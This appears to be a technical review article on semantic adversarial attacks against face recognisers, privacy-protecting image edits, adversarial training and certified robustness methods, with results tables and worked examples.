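### From single attributes to the whole latent space

An early attack of this type, *SemanticAdv* (2019), edits a chosen attribute of a face, such as its expression, and blends the generator's internal features for the original and edited faces. It succeeded in 67.7% of attempts against a real face verification service without querying the service beforehand. Existing defences against pixel changes failed to stop it.

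*StyleAdv* (Le and Carlsson, 2024) searches StyleGAN's latent space with no fixed limit on the edit. It minimises a loss that penalises visible change and movement in latent space, and rewards distance between the embeddings. Without further guidance, the search visibly turned some faces into somebody else. Steering it towards a chosen attribute, such as a beard or purple hair, preserved the likeness better.

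A year later, *DiffPrivate* (Le and Carlsson, 2025) replaced StyleGAN with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. One mode edits visible attributes, and the other makes subtler changes that should fool a recogniser but leave the person recognisable to people. Three recognisers that the method had no access to failed to match between 86.5% and 98.5% of the protected photos to their originals. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) continues this line of work and reports rates of 85.0% to 90.2% across four recognisers.

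Le and Carlsson made both tools for people who want to hide from recognisers, while Shapira and colleagues study the same edits as a threat to surveillance and access control. Oh described this overlap between privacy and security. To check that the edited pictures still looked like the person, Le and Carlsson used an automatic measure of visual similarity for DiffPrivate, while Shapira and colleagues asked people.

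### Seven recognisers under attack

Shapira and colleagues tested seven recognisers on 216 same-person pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and 156 from VGG-Face. They edited one photo in each pair and set each recogniser's match threshold so that 1 in 100 unedited different-person pairs would match. This threshold is lenient, and a stricter one would have made the attacks more successful. The attacker had full access to the recogniser (a white-box attack).

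The table gives robust accuracy averaged over the seven recognisers. The sizes for the two attacks are not comparable because they are distances in different latent spaces.

| Attack | Size of edit | LFW | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| BoundStyle | 1 | 93.1% | 81.3% |
| BoundStyle | 1.5 | 86.0% | 72.6% |
| BoundStyle | 2 | 74.1% | 59.7% |
| BoundStyle | 3 | 45.8% | 37.1% |
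| DiffPrivate | 1 | 99.0% | 74.2% |
| DiffPrivate | 2 | 98.5% | 66.5% |
| DiffPrivate | 3 | 94.6% | 51.3% |
| DiffPrivate | 4 | 73.5% | 31.8% |
| DiffPrivate | 5 | 43.7% | 21.7% |
| DiffPrivate | 6 | 35.4% | 16.3% |

None of the seven recognisers stood out as safe. At the largest BoundStyle setting on LFW, the best recogniser accepted 52.6% of pairs and the worst 39.5%. The choice of photos mattered more than the choice of recogniser. DiffPrivate at size 2 had almost no effect on LFW but made recognisers reject a third of the pairs from VGG-Face. Accuracy on unedited photos did not predict this difference, since it was about 99% on both datasets.

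### Visible change and hidden noise

An edit made with a generator can fool a recogniser because it changes how the person looks, or because it also leaves faint noise in the pixels, like the noise in adversarial examples from ten years earlier. If visible ageing causes the failure, people may also doubt that the image shows the same person, but if hidden noise causes it, people still see the same person and the recogniser has made an error.

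Shapira and colleagues conclude that BoundStyle works through visible change and DiffPrivate partly through hidden noise. Their best evidence comes from filters such as blurring and JPEG compression, which remove fine noise but do not change age or pose. In this test, the attacker did not know about the filters, which raised robust accuracy by at most 6.0 percentage points against BoundStyle but by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate.

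DiffPure, a stronger filter, adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. It raised robust accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points but lowered it against BoundStyle by up to 6.0 points. Le and Carlsson had already found a similar difference in their test on celebrity photos. After DiffPure was applied, DiffPrivate kept only 35% of people hidden, while the StyleGAN-based StyleAdv still hid 60%.

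The two studies' results for JPEG compression differ. Le and Carlsson found that DiffPrivate still hid 97% of people after compression. Their version had no limit on the size of the edit, whereas Shapira and colleagues imposed one, so the larger changes may have survived compression better.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how coarse or fine the pixel changes were. BoundStyle's were mostly coarse, like a shadow across a cheek, while DiffPrivate's included more fine detail. This is weaker evidence, since wrinkles and stubble are fine detail too. They also found that the five main directions of BoundStyle's edits in latent space looked like ageing, a change in lighting and nose shape, a younger and smoother face, a turn of the head, and a wider or narrower face.

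Another clue is how well an edit made against one recogniser works on others. On LFW, BoundStyle's success rate on other recognisers averaged 76% of its rate on the targeted one, compared with 43% for DiffPrivate. The vision transformer SwinT accepted 49% of pairs when DiffPrivate had direct access to it, but 90% to 97% when the edits were made against convolutional networks. Visible ageing affects every recogniser, while hidden noise tends to exploit the weaknesses of one network.

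Le and Carlsson write that DiffPrivate's subtler mode needs pictures with "hidden features that do not match their visual representation". A diffusion model tends to remove such features. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* describes a way to weaken this effect so that more of the protection survives.

### Training a recogniser on generated edits

In adversarial training, engineers attack a model as they train it to give the right answer anyway. Semantic attacks had been too slow or too weak for this. DiffPrivate takes about 79 seconds per photo and BoundStyle about 8. For training, Shapira and colleagues cut BoundStyle from 30 steps to 3, which weakened it surprisingly little. At the largest size, a standard recogniser, ResNet, accepted 51.2% of LFW pairs after 3 steps and 39.5% after 30.

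They call their training method StyleAT. It starts from an existing recogniser and continues to train it with a triplet loss, which compares three photos:

loss = max(0, sim(n, a) − sim(p, a) + μ)

Here a and p are two photos of Anna, and n is whichever stranger's photo in the current batch most resembles a. The loss is zero when the similarity between a and p exceeds the similarity between a and n by at least the margin μ. Anna's two photos had a similarity of 0.89 earlier. If the similarity between a and n is 0.44 and μ is 0.2, the loss is max(0, 0.44 − 0.89 + 0.2) = 0, and training changes nothing. If an edit lowers the similarity between Anna's photos to 0.50, the loss rises to 0.14, and training adjusts the network to raise that similarity again.

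StyleAT uses a weighted sum of three versions of this loss. The first uses only unedited photos, which preserves accuracy on them. The second uses a BoundStyle edit of photo a. The third adds pixel noise to that edit, to prepare the recogniser for attacks like DiffPrivate. For ResNet, the weights were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2. Training used 52,269 pairs of photos and took four days on eight graphics processors.

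The table shows how ResNet performed before and after StyleAT when the attacker had full access to whichever version was in use.

| Attack and size | LFW, before | LFW, after | VGG-Face, before | VGG-Face, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| BoundStyle, 1 | 93.5% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |
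| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8% | 86.6% | 30.3% | 41.9% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8% | 47.2% | 17.4% | 18.1% |

StyleAT did not worsen performance on unedited pairs, and it improved performance against DiffPrivate, which was not used in its training. But at the largest sizes the hardened recogniser still rejected about half of the LFW pairs and a far larger share of the VGG-Face pairs. With only 156 VGG-Face pairs, the small gains on that dataset could also be due to chance.

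The gains were much larger against an attacker who prepared the edits for the original recogniser without knowing about the new training. Against this attacker, RepVGG, the other hardened recogniser, accepted 88.9% of LFW pairs with the largest DiffPrivate edits. Without StyleAT, it accepted 38.0%, or 69.9% with the best simple filter.

Training against local disturbances did not help against visible changes. DOA, an older defence, trains a recogniser on faces with adversarial patches. It raised ResNet's accuracy on LFW against DiffPrivate at size 5 by 12.9 points, slightly more than StyleAT did, but lowered accuracy against the largest BoundStyle edits by 4.1 points for ResNet and 6.0 for RepVGG. The pixel-noise part of StyleAT added up to 9.3 points against DiffPrivate but changed accuracy against BoundStyle by only about one point in either direction. Robustness to faint noise seems largely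 separate from robustness to ageing.

These results were all measured against particular attacks, and none comes with a certificate. Shapira and colleagues suggest looking for proofs over the latent space in future work.

### What 181 people saw

The 181 viewers in the same study, a convenience sample, each judged 30 pairs of photos. Twenty pairs showed the same person, with one photo unedited and the other either unedited or altered by BoundStyle or DiffPrivate. The other ten showed different people. The researchers drew the photos at random from LFW and VGG-Face combined.

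The next table compares the viewers' accuracy on same-person pairs with that of the undefended ResNet. The last column combines the two collections, weighted by number of pairs, because the viewers saw photos from both.

| BoundStyle edit | People | ResNet, LFW | ResNet, VGG-Face | ResNet, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 85% | 99.1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 93.5% | 84.0% | 89.5% |
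| 1.5 | 57.3% | 83.8% | 72.4% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 48.2% | 70.8% | 59.6% | 66.1% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 39.5% | 34.6% | 37.4% |

People scored below the recogniser at every size. For edits of size 1 and 1.5, the difference is well beyond the margin of error on both collections, but at size 3 it could be due to chance. The result is surprising because BoundStyle is presented as an attack on machines and searches for edits that confuse the recogniser, not people.

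The viewers' answers also undermine the usual description of these edits. Shapira and colleagues define semantic attacks as slight changes that preserve the subject's identity, but even at size 1, viewers recognised only about three quarters as many pairs as they did without an edit. At size 2, more than half of their answers were "different". Robust accuracy therefore counts as failures some rejections that most viewers would agree with, even below the largest size.

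The results for DiffPrivate suggest the opposite. At size 5, people judged 54.5% of pairs correctly, and ResNet accepted 41.7% on LFW and 22.6% on VGG-Face. At size 6, the figures were 47.0% for people and 33.8% and 17.4% for ResNet. ResNet failed on many pairs in which people still saw the same person, as one would expect if hidden noise caused some of the failures. DiffPrivate is therefore the better example of an attack that exposes real errors, although a large share of viewers no longer recognised the person in its images either.

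The most serious weakness in the comparison between people and machines is that they may apply different standards. The researchers set ResNet's threshold to accept 1 in 100 strangers as a match. Viewers decide for themselves how much resemblance is enough, and a more cautious viewer answers "different" more often for both edited and unedited pairs. A stricter threshold would also lower ResNet's scores and might put them below the human ones.

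Comparing how much people and ResNet each lost from their own starting points reduces this problem. People lost about 20 points at size 1 and 52 at size 3, while ResNet, on the combined figures, lost 10 and 62. So small edits affected people more than ResNet, but the largest edits affected them less.

Most of the faces were probably also strangers to the viewers. People are far better at recognising faces they know, as Wang and colleagues note in their PerceptFace paper, and Anna's sister might well recognise her in a picture that a stranger would say shows someone else. The result is therefore limited to viewers who don't know the person, such as a border guard or a curious stranger. Some participants may also have answered "different" because an edited picture looked artificial.

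The averages also don't show whether people and ResNet rejected the same pairs. If they did, most of the recogniser's "failures" would agree with human judgement; otherwise, many would be real errors, and viewers would dispute some of the matches it accepted. Researchers could find out by scoring the recogniser against the viewers' majority answer for each pair.

As with caricatures, an automatic score cannot replace those viewers. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) compared tools that put one actor's face on another's performance for film and television. Faces made by one tool, InSwapper, had an average ArcFace similarity of 0.715 to the target actor, higher than the 0.677 for a real photo of that actor. The paper's own tool scored 0.601, yet raters preferred its results to InSwapper's in 98% of judgements about identity. InSwapper builds its faces from a recogniser's embedding,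 which may explain how they can score well on a recogniser without convincing people. A researcher who chose the limit β by a match score could easily misjudge whether people would still see the same person.

### Whether a hardened recogniser reduces privacy

Shapira and colleagues conclude that generated edits give limited privacy protection, because a recogniser trained with StyleAT can still recognise people who use them. The figures support this most clearly for photos already online. With the largest DiffPrivate edits on LFW, a user would have escaped the ordinary RepVGG in 62.0% of cases, but the same kind of photos would have hidden her in only 11.1% once the owner had hardened the recogniser. A user who could compute new edits against the hardened version would escape in half of cases, but few users have access to the recogniser they want to avoid.

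Le and Carlsson tested StyleAdv against a recogniser whose owner retrains it on the edited photos. For each of 20 people in turn, they edited 70% of the person's training photos and measured errors on unedited photos of that person. The error rate fell from 99.7% with the original recogniser to 35.9% after retraining. With Fawkes, the cloaking tool, it fell from 61.7% to 6.4%, no better than with no protection. StyleAdv's visible edits held up better than Fawkes but still lost most of their effect.

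This also happens outside the laboratory. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*, the makers of Fawkes found signs in early 2021 that Microsoft had trained its Azure service against their cloaks. Wang and colleagues took example pictures from the papers on four other protection tools, including GIFT, which searches a StyleGAN latent space. The commercial recogniser Face++ matched every picture to its original. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) finds that a recogniser that keeps adapting breaks existing protection methods, and proposes making a user's edits more varied so that the recogniser has less to learn from.

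This is what Oh's argument predicts for small edits, in which most viewers still see Anna. The evidence is less reassuring for edits outside the semantic class, because StyleAT trains on those too. Its training edits have size 3, and viewers recognised only a third of pairs at that size, although they saw edits from the full attack and might do better with the three-step version used in training. StyleAT labels each edited face with the recorded identity, so the recogniser learns to match Anna to faces that many people would take for someone else's.

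The hardened ResNet has learned this only in part. At size 3, its accuracy rose by 11.2 points on LFW but by less than one point on VGG-Face. The direction still matters for Oh's conclusion, because a company that trains on every edit within some latent distance has no reason to stop at the boundary of the class and no automatic way to find it.

Success in these tests is also weaker evidence for a large search than for a check at a door. At a rate of 1 false match in 100, a search through the photos of a million strangers would return about 10,000 of them. An investigator would need a much stricter threshold, and more of the edited photos would then fail to match. Shapira and colleagues did not test that setting, or edits that make one person pass for another. A recogniser that has learned to tolerate changes to a face could be at a disadvantage against such edits.

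### Hiding identity from machines only

Wang and colleagues developed PerceptFace, the tool described earlier that keeps a person familiar to friends, and they see little future in most of these filters. They argue that small adversarial changes give "a false sense of privacy" for four reasons: owners update their recognisers, no edit fools all recognisers, ordinary compression can remove the changes, and the methods are designed to favour appearance over privacy.

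The last reason is about the mathematics. A typical filter maximises the difference between two embeddings while keeping the change to the picture within a limit:

maximise D(f(x + Δx), f(x)), with ‖Δx‖ₚ ≤ ε

If no change within the limit fools the recogniser, the user gets a picture that looks fine and protects nothing. PerceptFace turns the problem round. It maximises the visual similarity S between the new face x̂ and the original, on condition that their embeddings are no longer similar:

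maximise S(x̂, x), with cos(f(x̂), f(x)) < τ

If the condition is hard to meet, the face changes more, and the user can see the change and decide whether to post the picture. In practice, a neural network learns to approximate this solution, so the condition is a training goal and does not hold for every photo.

The tool separates a face image into identity features, which come from ArcFace, and everything else, such as hair and background. It changes the identity features and generates a new face from both parts. Training penalises changes to the skin and nose the least because people notice them less. As a side effect, some users get a visibly larger nose.

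Among commercial recognisers, Amazon's failed to match any of the faces altered by PerceptFace to their originals, and Face++ failed on at least 99.0%. With Fawkes, Amazon's failed on at most 19.0% and Face++ on at most 3.0%. Twenty photos also stayed protected after the researchers uploaded them to five social networks and downloaded them again. When participants in a separate study chose which picture they would use, they picked PerceptFace's in 64.5% of cases and Fawkes's in 27.2%.

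PerceptFace's results look like the reverse of BoundStyle's, since people usually recognised the celebrities in its pictures and recognisers rarely matched its altered faces. Much of the difference probably comes from the tests, because BoundStyle's viewers mostly compared unfamiliar faces, while PerceptFace's had the easier task described earlier. Nobody has shown the two kinds of edit to the same viewers under the same conditions.

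Wang and colleagues expect the protection to last because PerceptFace gives the face a new identity rather than exploiting a flaw in a recogniser. This is doubtful if friends really can still recognise the person, because they must be using something in the picture that a machine could also learn to use. It could be the general look of the face, or the clothes and surroundings, which Wang and colleagues exclude from their analysis.

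Their results show a small sign of this. On one collection of celebrity photos, MobileFace, a small network, still matched 9.3% of altered faces, while the much larger IR152 matched only 1.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller networks recognise faces from coarser features, somewhat as a friend does at a glance. They expect future recognisers to use finer detail, which would favour their tool, but an owner who wanted to defeat the tool could train a recogniser to use coarse features instead.

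They recommend PerceptFace for photos of people doing something, such as playing football or attending a party, and advise against it for selfies and portraits, where viewers look closely at the face. They also warn that anyone who collects many pairs of original and altered faces could train a network to undo the change, and suggest limiting how often people can use the tool.

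## Certificates for rotation, lighting and generated edits

StyleAT has no certificate, so an attack that Shapira and colleagues did not try might succeed more often than the ones they tried. Testing can't rule this out, because even rotation between 0 and 30 degrees includes infinitely many angles, which a certificate would cover in full.

Researchers obtain certificates in two main ways. One is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that a network can produce over the whole allowed set. This gives a definite result, but the computation required rises steeply with the size of the network. The other is randomised smoothing, which needs only the network's outputs. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), smoothing has so far worked better with large models and datasets.

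### Randomised smoothing

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019. It turns a recogniser into a slower one that decides by vote:

1. Make many copies of the photo and add random noise to each. The noise on every pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original recogniser on every copy.
3. Give the most common answer.

Let pA be the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The vote then stays the same under every edit whose L2 size is below

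R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. Suppose σ = 0.5, and the recogniser labels 90% of the noisy copies as Anna and the other 10% as Clara. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula assumes the worst recogniser that fits these percentages. For that recogniser, all the copies named Clara lie beyond a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the photo, a distance of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. An edit moves the centre of the noise towards this boundary. After an edit of size 0.3, at least 75% of the copies are still named Anna. At 0.64, Anna's share could fall to 50%, and Clara could tie with her.

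A radius of 0.64 is small. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, and an edit of that size spread evenly over them would change each by less than one step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. When Anna's photo moved one pixel sideways in the earlier example, some pixels along her hairline changed by 0.8, and one such change is enough to put the photo outside the certified ball.

More noise can give a larger radius, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that too much of it destroys the information the recogniser needs. The radius also depends on the number of copies, because pA has to be estimated from a sample. If all of 100 copies get the name Anna, pA is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius can't exceed about 1.5σ. With 10,000 unanimous copies the limit rises to about 3.2σ, but the recogniser has to run 10,000 times. If the estimate for pA does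 not clearly exceed one half, the usual procedure returns no certificate.

At this confidence level, up to 1 in 1,000 photos may receive a certificate that doesn't hold. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, consider such certificates unsuitable for safety-critical uses and prefer the layer-by-layer kind. The certificate also applies only to the recogniser that votes, so an operator who certifies that version and then installs the faster original has no guarantee.

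A vote suits a recogniser that picks a name or answers "match" or "no match". *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) describes a certificate for embeddings instead, a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the smoothed embedding and the embedding of the original picture. Suppose this limit is 0.9 for every small edit of Anna's party photo, so that the two embeddings are at most 25.8 degrees apart. The party photo's own similarity to her reference photo was 0.89, or 27.3 degrees. The edited photo can therefore be at most 53.1 degrees from the reference, which means a similarity of at least 0.60, just enough to match at a threshold of 0.6.

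### Rotation, brightness and blur

Smoothing also works with random edits in place of random noise. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this for edits with a few known parameters.

Brightness is the simplest case. Brightening a photo by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it once by 0.3, so brightness changes add up as noise does. If the recogniser votes over copies with random brightness changes of σ = 0.3 and identifies Anna in 90% of them, the formula gives a radius of 0.38. The vote stays the same for every brightness change of up to 38% of the full range, even though such a change alters every pixel and lies far outside any small pixel ball. Blur works similarly, but its strength can't be negative, and Li and colleagues found that drawing random strengths from an exponential distribution gives better certificates than using a bell curve.

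Rotation is harder because software has to estimate new values between the pixels on a grid. As a result, turning a photo by 10 degrees and then by 5 does not give exactly the same picture as turning it by 15. Li and colleagues therefore divide the range of angles into many small steps, 556 in one of their tests, and certify the rotated picture at each step against ordinary pixel noise. They prove that every angle in between gives a picture within the certified radius of one of these steps.

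The table shows their results on 500 photos from ImageNet, a large image dataset of everyday objects and animals. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of the unedited photos correctly.

| Edit | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
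| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Change of size, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

The true robust accuracy of the TSS network lies between the first two columns. For brightness the two are almost equal, so little is left unknown. For shifts, nearly a fifth of the photos have neither a certificate nor a known successful attack. In the bottom row, the ordinary network withstood the attacks better than the one built for certification. An operator who expects photos of different sizes may therefore have to choose between a network that does well in tests and one with certificates.

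DeepG, an earlier tool, works layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value of every pixel over a range of angles. These ranges include every rotated picture, but also many pictures that no rotation produces, so DeepG may fail to certify a network that is robust. On the small photos of CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 62.5% for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 10.6% for up to 30, compared with 70.6% and 63.6% for TSS.

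For person recognition, rotation and brightness changes have an advantage over most other edits because Anna is still Anna when someone tilts the photo or turns on a lamp. Blur is less safe because enough of it makes her unrecognisable to anyone, so an allowed set for blur needs an upper limit checked with viewers.

### Paths through an image generator

Changes in age and expression have no formula like the one for rotation. An image generator can supply one, because moving in a straight line through its latent space changes the face gradually. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020), by Mirman and colleagues, certifies networks along such lines. Yuan and colleagues describe the approach as blending one picture into another, and warn that the pictures in between may change in other ways. For example, the gender may change on a line between two faces that look in different directions.

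Their own tool, GCert, is meant to avoid this by giving each kind of edit its own direction. It calculates how the picture changes with a small move from each point in the latent space, then separates these changes into perpendicular directions. This gave about 35 directions for a collection of celebrity faces. Yuan and colleagues also retrain the generator with a penalty on sudden jumps, so that a small move always makes a small change in the picture.

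Many networks are built from functions whose graphs are made of straight pieces. Such a network turns a straight line into a chain of straight pieces, so software can calculate exactly where the chain crosses the recogniser's threshold. Suppose the path makes Anna older, and the recogniser's score for "same person" falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.6 over the first half and from 0.6 to 0.4 over the second. With a threshold of 0.5, she matches for the first 75% of the path.

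To save work, software can check whole pieces instead. The first half of Anna's path matches throughout and the second half only in part, so between 50% and 100% of the path matches. Yuan and colleagues calculated such bounds for 100 pairs of small celebrity photos, changing one photo in each pair. The bounds below are for the share of edited pictures on which the recogniser's answer stayed the same.

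| Edit | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the face | 97.6% | 100% |
| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Size of the nose | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Eyes opened or closed, or glasses added | 60.3% | 69.7% |

The upper bounds imply that at least 30% of the edits to the eyes changed the recogniser's answer, and no better analysis could remove those failures. The figures are averages along paths, so even 97.6% does not guarantee that the answer never changes. Each figure also covers only one direction of editing, and a picture in which Anna is both older and wearing glasses lies off both the ageing line and the glasses line.

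### Pose, age and glasses together

Smoothing can cover such combinations. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, applied it to ArcFace and FaceNet along five directions in StyleGAN's latent space. The directions control pose, age, gender, smile and glasses. Each has a limit ε: 0.8 for smile, 0.2 for gender and 0.5 for the others. An edit that changes them by δ₁ to δ₅ belongs to the allowed set if

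(δ₁/ε₁)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ≤ 1

A change of 0.3 in age and 0.4 in smile gives 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, which is below the limit of 1, so the set includes it. A change of 0.5 in age alone reaches the limit.

In an ordinary attack within the allowed set, ArcFace still picked the right person out of 100,000 in 84.9% of cases, and two versions of FaceNet did in 76.9% and 71.0%. The attack changed glasses disproportionately for all three models, which fits the weakness Yuan and colleagues found around the eyes. Pérez and colleagues then tried to certify 500 faces and found the certified accuracy within that set "remarkably low".

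Stronger attacks may be able to fool these recognisers, as the paper concludes, but a missing certificate doesn't prove it. The smoothed recogniser takes a vote over many altered copies of a face. ArcFace and FaceNet weren't trained for that, so the smoothed version may be less accurate than the original. The formula also assumes the least robust recogniser that fits the votes, and the real one may be more robust.

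In the same study, the three recognisers' accuracy under attack fell from around 85% with 5,000 people in the collection to around 70% with a million. An identification certificate, such as one that the nearest person is Anna, holds only for the collection that the operator used, and adding one lookalike can invalidate it. A verification certificate does not depend on the collection, because verification uses a fixed reference photo and threshold.

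### Certificates from 2026

The newest certified figures for face photos concern smiles, not identity. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) observe that ordinary noise spreads in all directions, including many in which real photos never differ. Their method finds the 500 photos most similar to the one in question, measures how they vary, and adds large noise in the directions where they vary a lot and little elsewhere.

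The certified region becomes a stretched ball. If similar photos have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a radius of 0.64 covers edits of up to 1.28 in the first direction and 0.064 in the second. The table gives the share of 100 CelebA faces for which a smile detector was both correct and certified.

| Noise scale σ | Ordinary noise | Noise shaped by similar photos |
|---|---|---|
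| 0.02 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 92% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 86% |

Under heavy noise the detector outputs "no smile" for every face, so the two 45% figures reflect the share of faces that are not smiling rather than partial success. Niazi and colleagues also caution that the same σ does not correspond to the same size of edit in both columns, so the table overstates the new method's advantage.

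Its use for identifying people looks doubtful. The photos most similar to Anna's will mostly show other people, and the directions in which they vary include the differences between those people and her. Niazi and colleagues report that their noise alters eye shape, skin tone and hair. It also produces "altered smiles", so even the smile certificate may cover pictures whose correct answer has changed.

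Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) do not use a generator in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*. The models they study turn pictures and text into directly comparable embeddings, and give a picture the label whose embedding is nearest. Two phrases, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane. The method rotates the picture's embedding within that plane and solves for the exact point where the nearest label changes. In one example, the label stays "gyoza" up to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, then becomes "samosa".

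With a similar model for faces, one could write "a photo of an old woman" and get a certificate without collecting any photos of ageing. But the proof covers only a path of embeddings, and it doesn't require evidence that a real picture of an older Anna would have an embedding on that path.

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use pictures of birds and objects to certify robustness to small moves in a generator's latent space and to changes in a limited number of listed traits. The trait certificates might suit faces, where the traits could be glasses, a beard and a fringe. They use the answer two classifiers agree on as the reference label for each generated picture, and they do not claim a universal guarantee.

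### What the proofs leave out

A certificate over a latent space covers the pictures that the generator makes. No calculation on the recogniser can show whether these include the edits that people make. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that GCert can't certify a kind of edit that was missing from the generator's training data, but they say users can add examples, and that a few dozen are often enough for a new edit. This helps with edits that somebody has already thought of, but not with new kinds that future photo apps introduce.

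A generator's version of an edit may differ from the real edit, even when the edit is a familiar one. Yuan and colleagues checked rotations and shifts by measuring the resulting pictures, and all of them passed. They could not check changes to a face this way, because there is no correct picture of Anna with a slightly larger nose to compare with. Pérez and colleagues used only faces generated by StyleGAN. Certifying a real photo would first require finding latent coordinates that reproduce it, and the proof would not cover any detail lost in that step.

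The proofs also assume that every picture in the set shows the same person. Pérez and colleagues set their limits by looking at generated faces that "arguably" kept their identity, without asking other viewers. The faces belonged to no real person, so there was no recorded identity to check them against. Pérez and colleagues also note that StyleGAN's directions are not fully separate, so changing a face's age may change other features too. The viewers in Shapira and colleagues' study often saw a different person after edits meant to preserve identity, which suggests that judging such limits by eye is risky.

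Head replacement lies outside all these sets. One could draw a line through latent space from Anna's face to a stranger's, but a recogniser certified along it would call the stranger Anna. Drawings are partly covered, because GCert can handle an artistic style if someone trains a generator for it. Yuan and colleagues found that such styles changed a face recogniser's answers much more easily than rotation did. But a certificate for one generator's style wouldn't cover a caricature that lengthens Anna's chin and leaves out her nose.

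Another gap appears when the operator doesn't know a photo's history. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate can also preserve mistakes an attacker has already caused. If someone has edited Anna's photo so that the recogniser names Clara, the edited photo can itself be certified as "Clara". The certificate guarantees only that any original within the certified distance would have got the same answer, so it gives no warning of a larger edit.

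### When a limited certificate is worth having

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection improves security, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make operators careless about everything else. Their argument concerns how people describe and use certificates, and it is stronger in some settings than in others.

This objection is weak where the operator controls the camera. At an office gate, light changes during the day and people tilt their heads, but nobody can submit an image file. A certificate for brightness and small rotations covers variation that will occur, and an engineer can write the range into a contract and check it. The gate still needs other protection against masks and printed photos.

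Certificates also help developers compare and repair recognisers. Yuan and colleagues' bounds suggest that the eyes are a weak spot, even if one doubts the generator, and a developer could respond by adding training photos of people with and without glasses. These uses depend less on whether the allowed set matches what people will do.

The case for certificates is weakest for uploaded pictures, because the sender chooses the edit and can replace a head even if the system is certified against changes in brightness. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can guide an attacker's search by showing where it would fail, and they recommend showing them only to people with trusted access. That restriction would also withhold the certificates from a user who wants to hide, who could use them to avoid filters that won't protect her.

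## Small edits that change the right answer

An edit can stay within a pixel limit and still change what a picture shows. A guarantee that the model's answer will stay the same within that limit then preserves a wrong answer. So although nobody expects a little noise to turn Anna into someone else, even a certificate for faint pixel changes may need viewers to check whether the right answer has changed.

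Such a picture is called an invariance-based adversarial example. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an edited image within a distance ε of the original that people label differently from the original, even though the model gives both images the same answer. In an ordinary adversarial example, the model changes its answer even though people give both images the same label.

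### Networks that ignore what people see

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the term and measured how much of a picture a network can ignore. They built an image classifier that also runs backwards. It turns a photo into a long list of numbers, but only 1,000 of them, one for each category, decide the answer. They combined these 1,000 numbers from one photo with all the other numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photo but received exactly the same 1,000 category scores as the first. An approximate version of the attack worked on ResNet-152, a standard network that can't run backwards.

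Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the usual training method, which only requires a network to find enough clues to separate the categories. If Anna wore red glasses in every training photo and nobody else did, a recogniser could learn to identify her by the glasses alone.

Their edits had no size limit. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attack without a limit is trivial, because any photo that a model already gets wrong would count as an edited version of some other photo. They therefore looked for small edits, within the limits where researchers had claimed or proved that models were robust.

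### When two allowed sets overlap

A guarantee can also fail for a purely logical reason. Let x₁ and x₂ be two photos with different correct labels, and suppose that some picture z belongs to both of their allowed sets. The guarantee for x₁ requires f(z) = f(x₁), and the guarantee for x₂ requires f(z) = f(x₂). It follows that

f(x₁) = f(z) = f(x₂)

The model gives both photos the same answer, so it is wrong about at least one of them. The same is true of any classifier that is constant on each set, so more training data or a larger network would make no difference.

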